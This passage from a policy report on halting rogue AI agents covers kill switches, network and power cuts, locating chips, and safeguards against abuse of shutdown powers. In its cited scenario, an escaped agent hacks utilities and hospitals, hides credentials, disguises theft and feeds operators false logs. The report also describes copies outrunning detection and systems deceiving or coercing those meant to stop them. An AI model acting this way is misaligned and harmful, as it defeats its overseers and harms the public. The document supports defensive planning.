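Following the NCSC's advice on everyday network design makes those cuts easier. The agency recommends blocking all connections by default and allowing only those a task requires. An operator that has allowed only five connections can close those five in an emergency without first having to find out what its agents are using. The NCSC also advises running agents, their supporting systems and the model separately where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Separation gives the operator a network link to cut between an agent and its model, which doesn't exist if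 both run on the same server.

Turner also describes a four-level scale of network restrictions. At the lowest level, agents have unrestricted access. At the highest, they have no outside connection and use a model on the organisation's own computers. These agents can do little harm to outsiders, but cutting the organisation's internet connection would not stop them. The operator would need a separate way to cut their connection to the model.

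The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, and moving to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective.

### When officials would want to cut the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines how an order to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity would work in practice. It concludes that no US federal or state authority could currently do this lawfully and fast enough. The paper treats a power cut as the last of six responses because it is the most costly and least precise.

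| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on equipment the developer doesn't control |
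| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network companies and the data centre | Too many companies have to act, and legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect it from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

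Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous agent on identifiable hardware, because officials might disregard legal obstacles in an extreme emergency. In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model for private use, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent in a data centre where it rents space. The developer's contract limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware.

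Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It also starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, adapts faster than the people defending against it, and feeds the firm false logs that show nothing wrong.

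The first three responses fail in this scenario because the logs are false, the list of credentials is incomplete and the developer has no switch. The paper adds that such failures may not be independent. A capable system could cause them by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it, or by compromising the computers that would carry out their order.

The data centre can still turn off the firm's rented machines. If it refuses, a court could order the shutdown. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route when private firms don't act voluntarily. But a court takes time. If the agent had broken into 300 organisations in 30 days, it would break into 30 more during a three-day wait at the same pace. The paper calls cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop" and identifies five ways it could fail, including that the hardware may be hard to find, the site may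 have backup power, and it may be unclear which laws and institutions apply.

Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act would help little in their scenario. A mid-sized firm would probably earn less from the system than the bill's $500 million threshold. The developer might well exceed the threshold, but it couldn't stop an agent it doesn't run.

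### Backup power

The US government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has recently used them to keep power flowing. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from closing old coal plants. A government willing to read these powers so broadly might also try to use them to cut power to a data centre, but the company running it could challenge that in court.

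US officials have already told data centres to switch from the grid to backup generators, which could keep the computers running. In July 2026, the Department of Energy told data centres on the East Coast to do this during a heatwave, to free up electricity for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). On 12 October, the department issued an emergency order that led the grid operator PJM to direct data centres and other large customers to switch to backup power if necessary. The department put the country's unused backup generation at 35 gigawatts (The National, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

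Texas has begun to approve data centers on condition that they can cut their use of grid power at short notice. In May, regulators required a 760-megawatt campus beside a gas plant to be able to reduce its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from the grid operator, according to *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an essay from an investment firm. Such an agreement would be useful in an AI emergency because the grid operator already knows whom to call and how quickly the site must respond. But the campus could comply by switching to backup power, which would leave its AI agents running. A condition meant for AI emergencies would have to require the site to turn off its computers.

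Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. If a site has enough fuel for 48 hours, its agents can keep working for two days after the utility disconnects it, or longer if fuel trucks arrive. To stop them sooner, someone has to turn off the generators. If the data centre's staff are willing to do that, they could instead switch off only the dangerous agent's machines, without affecting other customers. A grid cut is therefore most useful where the staff won't help and the backup power is small or fails.

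Chip licences would make a power cut more effective. Petrie's usage allowance returns to zero when a chip loses power, so even a brief cut would keep the chips off until the authority issued new licences. Working generators would prevent this by keeping the chips powered.

### Finding the machines

To stop agents by isolating a data centre or cutting its power, authorities must first know that the agents are running there. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a range of scenarios. In the best case, an AI system has reached only a few data centres, which authorities can easily find and shut down, perhaps by tracing its internet address. In the worst case, many copies run on personal computers or on a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), and tracing them could be effectively impossible.

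Even a thousand agent programs on a thousand home computers are easy to stop if they all use one company's hosted model. Agents are hard to stop when they use a model that people can download and run themselves. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect the sites that could run a dangerous system to be smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have trained it.

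Records of chip sales could narrow the search. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, or to inspecting data centres regularly, but they give a low readiness rating to chips that report their own location.

Ansari is more optimistic about a software method that locates a chip by measuring delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 km there and back, so the chip is within 300 km of the server. Network delays can make the chip appear farther away than it is, but not closer. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would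 cost less than $1 million over several years.

This locates a chip that responds, but doesn't show which agents it is running. A data centre's electricity use shows roughly how much computing takes place there, but Ansari notes that it can't by itself distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. Software that sorts workloads has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when the cloud provider cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Recognising training is also a different task from finding one dangerous agent among thousands of ordinary ones.

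### One data centre or a thousand computers

The number of locations changes both the chance of success and the harm to others.

| | One identified data centre | A thousand private computers |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The data centre, if necessary under a court order | Many owners and internet companies, perhaps in several countries |
| Chip licences | Could work once the chips have them | Ordinary home computers would probably lack them |
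| Network | A few companies can isolate the site | Each connection needs its own block |
| Electricity | Backup power has to run out or be switched off | Whole neighbourhoods would lose power |
| If one machine is missed | Staff can search the building again | The remaining copy may spread |

If investigators have a 95% chance of finding the agents at any given location, their chance of finding them all is 36% with 20 locations. With 1,000 locations it is practically zero, because they will miss about 50. If those 50 copies double once a day, there will be 1,000 again in just over four days. Colgan and colleagues accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on an agent that can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

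Measures against widely scattered copies would harm far more people than the earlier ones. Barnett and colleagues suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, and attacking the copies with cyberweapons, but are unsure whether any of these could work. In a paper for RAND, Vermeer explores a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to combat the rogue system. The first two would also disable hospitals, payment systems and the communications that emergency staff need. A mistake would do so much harm that, under the stopping rule, only a near-certain catastrophe could justify them.

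Preventing the spread is much cheaper. To run more copies of itself, an agent needs computers, and usually money to rent them. Barnett and colleagues therefore propose strict identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance work platforms. They also suggest searching for security flaws before an agent can exploit them, and running campaigns that urge people not to cooperate with a rogue system. In the Brown scenario, an identity check alone would have failed because the agent used its owner's verified account. The cloud provider would also have had to notice that the account was doing something its owner had never asked for.

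## Abuse of emergency powers, and rules for review and restart

Anyone who can stop a dangerous population of agents can also stop a useful one. An official might do it to punish a company, a competitor might do it to win that company's customers, and an intruder might do it to extort money. An authority may also stop agents for a good reason but keep them stopped long after the danger has passed.

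### Officials who stop a company or silence speech

Governments often switch off communications to control what people can say and learn. In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns. Another 64 accompanied protests, and authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of those. The report was published by Access Now, which campaigns against all shutdowns. The count relies on technical measurements, news reports and personal accounts, and Rosson and Anthonio warn that it may have missed some cases.

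US law gives the president a similar power. Section 706 of the Communications Act (*Title 47—Telecommunications § 606* in the U.S. Code) lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. Closing telephone lines and other wire facilities requires a war or a threat of one. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) criticises the section because the president can use it without asking Congress. A Justice Department opinion read the power to control radio stations as allowing the president to block single messages that would harm national security or foreign policy. This narrower power was better suited to censorship than the broad one, even though a narrow stop usually does less damage.

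Among AI companies, Anthropic has the best-documented claim of retaliation. Early in 2026 it refused to let the US government use its models for domestic mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons. In March the government declared the company a supply chain risk under two different laws, which allowed the government to bar contractors from using Anthropic's products. A federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The court accepted the government's finding that Anthropic could manipulate the software, because the company trained the model and could in theory send updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic has challenged the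 ruling, and the designation remains in force.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the June 2026 directive was another case of selective treatment of a disfavoured firm. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks said the government had acted reluctantly, after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Outsiders can't tell which account is right because the letter and the evidence are still unpublished, and that would be a problem even if the order was justified.

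### People who profit from an alarm

Amazon, whose warning prompted the June directive, both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, as the think tank CEPA (2026) notes. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* says that executives of other technology companies also raised concerns. Nobody has shown that any of them acted in bad faith, and Amazon stood to lose money on its stake in Anthropic. But a competitor acting in bad faith could use the same channel.

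There is no well-documented case of someone profiting from a false alarm about AI agents. The analysis of MakerDAO's shutdown module described how this could work with a cryptocurrency. Someone could do the same with shares by betting against a company and then falsely reporting that its agents are dangerous.

People also raise false alarms without hope of profit. Perez cites a British train operator that recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018. These uses caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each, even though misusing the alarm is an offence.

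### Forged orders and seized switches

In Computer Weekly, TJ Marlin warns that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract anyone who wanted to steal it, fake a shutdown order or demand a ransom.

Intruders have already taken over an emergency shutdown system at a petrochemical plant. They entered the plant's office network, moved through the industrial network and installed malware called Triton on the safety controllers. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the malware gave them complete remote control of the safety system. It accidentally shut down the plant in August 2017. The US government has attributed the malware to a Russian state research institute.

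The Triton malware was designed to make the safety system it targeted fail or behave unsafely. An intruder who controls a kill switch for agents could likewise halt useful agents, or quietly disable the switch before releasing harmful ones. Checking who signed a stop order protects against unauthorized shutdowns, but protecting against a disabled switch requires regular tests and a separate way to stop the agents.

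CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a mandatory switch is a security hole. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed access for the government. The comparison is weak because the flaw a researcher found a year later let users evade that access and didn't let outsiders read their messages. It is also weak for models that a company hosts itself, since the company can already switch them off and would still carry out any shutdown under the House bill. The objection is much stronger against a single remote control that works on every company's agents.

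### Measures that outlast the danger

Rosson and Anthonio found that 75 internet shutdowns in 33 countries continued from 2025 into 2026. But most shutdowns are short. The Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025*, which uses its own methods, recorded 916 shutdowns, of which 70.8% lasted a day or less and about 42 (4.6%) lasted more than 30 days.

Under Section 706, the power over wire facilities ends no later than six months after the war or threat of war is over, and Congress can end it sooner by resolution. The power to close radio stations has no stated end.

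Even the six-month limit depends on someone declaring the war over. For the purposes of section 706, Congress set the end of the Second World War at 25 July 1947, nearly two years after Japan surrendered. President Truman had revoked the wartime order on the control of radio stations only five months before that date. A measure with a fixed expiry date avoids this problem because it lapses unless someone extends it.

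### What each safeguard costs in time

Some safeguards delay a stop, while others apply only after it. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | Delay before agents stop |
|---|---|---|
| Signed orders | Forgery | Under a second |
| Two-party approval | A corrupt official or a stolen key | Minutes, or longer if someone is asleep |
| Separating the alarm from the order | Alarms raised for profit | Minutes to hours |
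| Written reasons | Stops without evidence | Half an hour, or none if they can follow |
| Automatic expiry | Measures that outlast the danger | None |
| Court review | Unlawful or excessive orders | Days, or none if it can follow |
| Compensation | Careless orders | None, unless it makes officials hesitate |
| Penalties | Alarms in bad faith | None, unless they make honest people hesitate |
| Public log | Secret orders | Seconds |

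A signed order carries a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It should name the agents, the measure, and the start and end times. It also needs a single-use serial number so that nobody can reuse an old order. Perez proposes that the recipient check both who sent the order and whether that person may require that particular stop. For example, a duty officer's key might authorize a one-hour pause but not a one-week pause.

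A fraudster could imitate the ultimatum the government issued in June. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government delivered the 90-minute ultimatum by telephone at 1 p.m. and cited only a "national security threat".

Signatures don't protect the switch itself. For plants like the one attacked with the Triton malware, the FBI recommends isolated safety networks, locked cabinets, regular audits of the physical keys, and an alarm whenever a controller is in the mode that allows reprogramming. The operator of an AI kill switch could similarly alert an outside party whenever anyone changes the switch's settings.

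The delay from two-party approval depends on how many people hold keys. Suppose each of five officials has a 90% chance of answering within 15 minutes and a 1% chance of being corrupt or having had their key stolen. If an order requires two named officials, both will answer in time in 81% of emergencies. If any two of the five are enough, an order will be possible in 99.95% of emergencies. The chance that wrongdoers hold enough keys to issue an order is 4.9% when one key is enough and 0.1% when two are needed. These figures assume that the officials are independent. If they all owe their jobs to the same minister, the second key adds little protection, so someone from another organisation should hold it.

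Separating the alarm from the shutdown order means that whoever raises the alarm hands over the evidence and lets someone else decide whether to shut the agents down. They should also have to declare any financial interest. Competitors should be allowed to raise alarms, because they may understand the technology better than anyone else outside the company. But someone has to check their claims, and War on the Rocks attributes the June episode to the lack of a trusted, standard process for checking such claims.

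Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, proposes borrowing a process from software security. The government would privately show the company the flaw and set a deadline for repairing it. Regulators would take stronger measures only if the repair failed. This process suits a flaw that nobody is exploiting yet, but not agents that are already attacking someone.

A shutdown order could take effect immediately and lapse after an hour if the authority hadn't supplied written reasons. In June, about nine hours passed between the telephone call and users losing access to Fable 5, so spending half an hour writing reasons would have made little difference.

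Stated reasons also let a court check whether an order is broader than the evidence justifies. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court suspended the halt, criticising the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. An order to stop every agent that uses a given model could rest on the same kind of assumption.

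The department withdrew its order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that this didn't breach the injunction, which covered only the original order. An expiry rule would have the same loophole if an authority could reissue an expired order. Perez therefore wants every renewal to require a fresh showing of necessity. The US Clean Air Act provides a precedent for short orders, letting the environmental regulator act without a court for up to 60 days when a lawsuit isn't feasible. For agents that process payments, the limit would have to be hours or days.

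Ordinary lawsuits are too slow to correct a wrongful stop. Anthropic waited about five months for a ruling on one supply chain designation and six for the other. Legion LegalTech, a customer, filed the first lawsuit against the June directive 11 days after the order, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Emergency review therefore needs a judge on call and a hearing within a day or two. Customers should also be able to request a hearing, since the company may choose not to challenge the order in order to stay on good terms with the government.

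Section 706 provides a model for paying compensation quickly. An owner who rejects the government's figure receives 75% of it immediately and can sue for more. But this applies only to facilities that the government uses or controls. The section provides no compensation for facilities that the government closes, and most emergency stops of agents would be closures. A law on AI could require compensation for any freeze that a review found unjustified, including for customers' losses. The money should come from a central fund, because an agency that paid from its own budget might hesitate to order a necessary stop.

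The penalties in section 706 apply only to people who disobey the president, not to officials who misuse the power. A law on agents could punish both groups, along with anyone who fabricates evidence to raise an alarm. It could exempt people who make honest mistakes. The British rail figures suggest that fines alone won't prevent every malicious alarm.

A public log should list every emergency order, but publishing the evidence immediately might help an attacker. The authority could instead publish a digital fingerprint of the file containing its evidence and reasons. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the authority later released the file, anyone could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had rewritten the reasons.

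### A short freeze for one party, a long one for several

These safeguards can be combined so that the shortest freeze is easy to start and each extension needs more agreement and evidence. One possible allocation follows.

| Freeze | Who must agree | Evidence | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | One accredited validator, or the authority's duty officer | One signal, with an entry in the log | 1 hour |
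| Extended | A second party from another organisation | A second, independent source and written reasons | 1 day |
| Long | The authority and three of five members of a technical panel, after hearing the company | A finding that no milder measure would remove the danger | 1 week |
| Renewed | A judge | New evidence each time | 30 days |

An accredited validator is one the authority has approved in advance. Each party may start a short freeze of the same agents only once a week. The limits don't apply to operators, which can pause their own agents for as long as they like.

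Nobody has tried this arrangement on AI agents, but the stopping rule gives a rough test of it. Suppose that wrongly stopping a bank's payment agents costs $500,000 a day, and that releasing them if they are dangerous causes $1 million of harm, no matter when they are released.

| Decision | Extra cost if there is no danger | Worthwhile if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze for an hour | $21,000 | 2% |
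| Extend to a day | $479,000 | 32% |
| Extend to a week | $3 million | 75% |
| Renew for 30 days | $15 million | 94% |

In the earlier example, an alarm was right 8.7% of the time, which justifies freezing the agents for an hour but not for a day. If a second, independent detector also raises an alarm, the probability that the first was right rises to 90%, which is enough to justify a freeze of a week. If the second detector doesn't raise an alarm, the probability falls to 0.5% and the freeze should lapse. Even a 90% probability doesn't justify renewing the freeze for 30 days, because by then the operator should have repaired the fault or moved the work to a fallback.

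The allocation also limits what a single wrongdoer can do. A corrupt duty officer could cost this bank about $21,000 a week, whereas an 18-day order like the June directive would cost it $9 million. Without the once-a-week limit, the officer could start a new freeze every hour. If five authorised parties conspired, they could keep the agents frozen for five hours a week, or 3% of the time. A thief with a validator's key would face the same limit if the key worked for only one company's agents, but a key that worked for every company could halt thousands of populations in the same hour.

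In the June case, the rules would have allowed a one-hour freeze based on Amazon's report. A second party would then have had to check the report, and might have discovered that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, as Anthropic's tests later showed.

The July attack is a harder test of the procedure. A validator watching OpenAI's evaluations could have frozen them on 27 June, when staff chose to continue, but the freeze would have helped only if a second party had recognised the danger within the hour. Hugging Face couldn't have used the procedure, because it didn't know whose agents were attacking it.

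The design also has to allow for a second party that doesn't answer. If the freeze then lapsed, an attacker could end it by jamming the telephones, but if it continued indefinitely, one party could keep the agents frozen for as long as the others stayed silent. A reasonable compromise is to extend the freeze automatically once, for three hours, and record the extension in the log.

### When safeguards delay a necessary stop

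The main objection to these rules is that agents may do their damage while people are still collecting signatures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took only 26 minutes to start sharing working credentials. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* warns that the power to stop a model can become a political or commercial weapon if too few people hold it, but may be useless when it matters most if too many share it.

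Most of the review can follow the stop. Under the proposed allocation, only the signature check comes before a short freeze. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect within days of the second crash, letting only aircraft already in the air complete their flights. The AI Kill Switch Act would also keep an order in force while the company appealed.

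Acting before checking isn't always worth the cost, though. In the bank example, a short freeze after each alarm costs an average of $19,000 in needless interruptions. Freezing first is better than waiting an hour for the second detector only if at least 23% of the harm would happen during that hour. For a danger that builds up over days, the authority should check first.

Review after a shutdown also can't repair all the damage. Perez cites estimates that the Gulf of Mexico lost about 60,000 jobs around the time of the drilling halt and that deepwater permits fell by about 71%, although the spill itself must have contributed. Reviewers may also be too cautious, because someone who releases agents that then cause harm will be blamed, whereas few people will notice an unnecessary extra day of freezing. Automatic expiry helps because reviewers have to justify continuing the freeze rather than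 ending it.

Letting several authorities order a stop can prevent one slow regulator from blocking it. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European regulator on 12 March, while the FAA waited until 13 March. But each additional authority can also make a mistake.

### What has to happen before agents restart

When a freeze expires, the operator is free to restart its agents but doesn't have to.

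The plant attacked with the Triton malware may have restarted too soon. The FBI reports that the intruders used the malware in June 2017 and again in August. Perez mentions press reports that the plant had also shut down in June. If those reports are right, the plant restarted while the intruders still had access to its systems, which gave them two more months to work.

To find the cause, investigators need the exact version of the model, the agents' programs and settings, the logs, the messages between agents, and the record of which agent started which. They also need the list of revoked credentials, the contents of any queues, and the shutdown order with its reasons. The operator should store copies where the agents can't change them. Intruders may want these files too. After the August attack on the plant, the attackers broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded.

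Perez found no law that specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. In June, the government and Anthropic settled the question in private letters, and access was restored in stages. Maldonado objects that the public still doesn't know the conditions for switching a model back on. Perez wants every emergency order to state those conditions and name who can certify that the operator has met them.

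The decision to restart should involve three parties. The operator repairs the fault, because it knows the system best. An independent evaluator tests the repair, because the operator loses money every day the agents are idle and so has a reason to approve the repair too early. The authority that issued the shutdown order then lifts it or explains in writing which condition remains unmet. If the authority does neither by a set deadline, the operator should be able to go straight to a judge.

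### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

The grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 616 days, from 13 March 2019 to 18 November 2020. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes the work done during that time, and most of it has a counterpart for AI agents.

| What happened with the 737 MAX | Counterpart for agents |
|---|---|
| The FAA and others identified seven safety issues behind the two crashes | Investigators identify every fault behind the incident |
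| Boeing redesigned the software to rely on two flight control computers at once | The operator repairs the fault and adds an independent check |
| The FAA tested the software's response to failures, audited its development and flew the aircraft | An evaluator replays the incident and tests failures such as a lost stop signal |
| Crews from four airlines took part in workload tests | The staff on duty practise noticing and stopping the fault |
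| Experts with no part in the original certification reviewed the changes | The evaluator is someone who didn't approve the agents in the first place |
| The public commented on the design changes and pilot training | Customers comment on the conditions for restarting |

The independent review mattered because the FAA had certified the original design and so had its own reputation to protect. The aviation authorities of Brazil, Canada and Europe also helped evaluate the new pilot training. In September 2020, the head of the FAA took the training and flew the aircraft for two hours.

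After the FAA lifted the grounding order, airlines still had to meet conditions before flying the 737 MAX again. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required pilot training and maintenance as well as corrections to each aircraft. The FAA also inspected each newly built aircraft and approved each US airline's training programme. American Airlines resumed 737 MAX flights on 29 December 2020, nearly six weeks after the order ended, according to Law360's *Aviation Watch*. United planned to follow in February and Southwest in March.

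The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX return to service once Boeing had removed the known hazards, without waiting for a complete explanation of the crashes. The Ethiopian investigation was still under way. This is a sensible standard for agents too, since investigators may never fully explain why a model behaved as it did.

Few businesses could leave their agents idle for 20 months. Much of the process could go faster than it does for aircraft, because replaying an incident in software takes hours, while scheduling crews and test flights takes weeks. However, a corrected aircraft stays as approved until someone modifies it, while a model provider may update the model behind an agent at any time. The approval should therefore name a specific model version and lapse if the model changes.

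### Returning in stages

Restarting agents in stages limits the damage if the repair has failed. In the online shop, the fault produced 300 refunds a minute across 24 teams, and the platform needed seven minutes to stop it. If the fault came back and again took seven minutes to stop, the shop would issue another 2,100 refunds with all 24 teams running, but only about 88 with one team running.

The length of each stage should depend on how rare the fault is. Suppose it appears in one task in 1,000 and a team of 25 agents handles 500 tasks a day. If the repair failed, the fault would have only a 39% chance of showing up on the first day. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the shop would need about 3,000 tasks, which would take one team six days. Four teams could finish in a day and a half, but would expose four times as many customers at once.

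Before each stage, the operator should give the agents new credentials, clear old instructions from the queues and raise the population cap just enough for the next group. It should also decide in advance at which readings it would return the agents to the previous stage.

Some faults appear only when many agents run together. A trial with 25 agents would show little about a message board that needs hundreds of participants or a shared service that fails under heavy load. The operator therefore has to keep watching traffic, spawn rates and shared files each time it adds agents, even if all the smaller groups behaved well.
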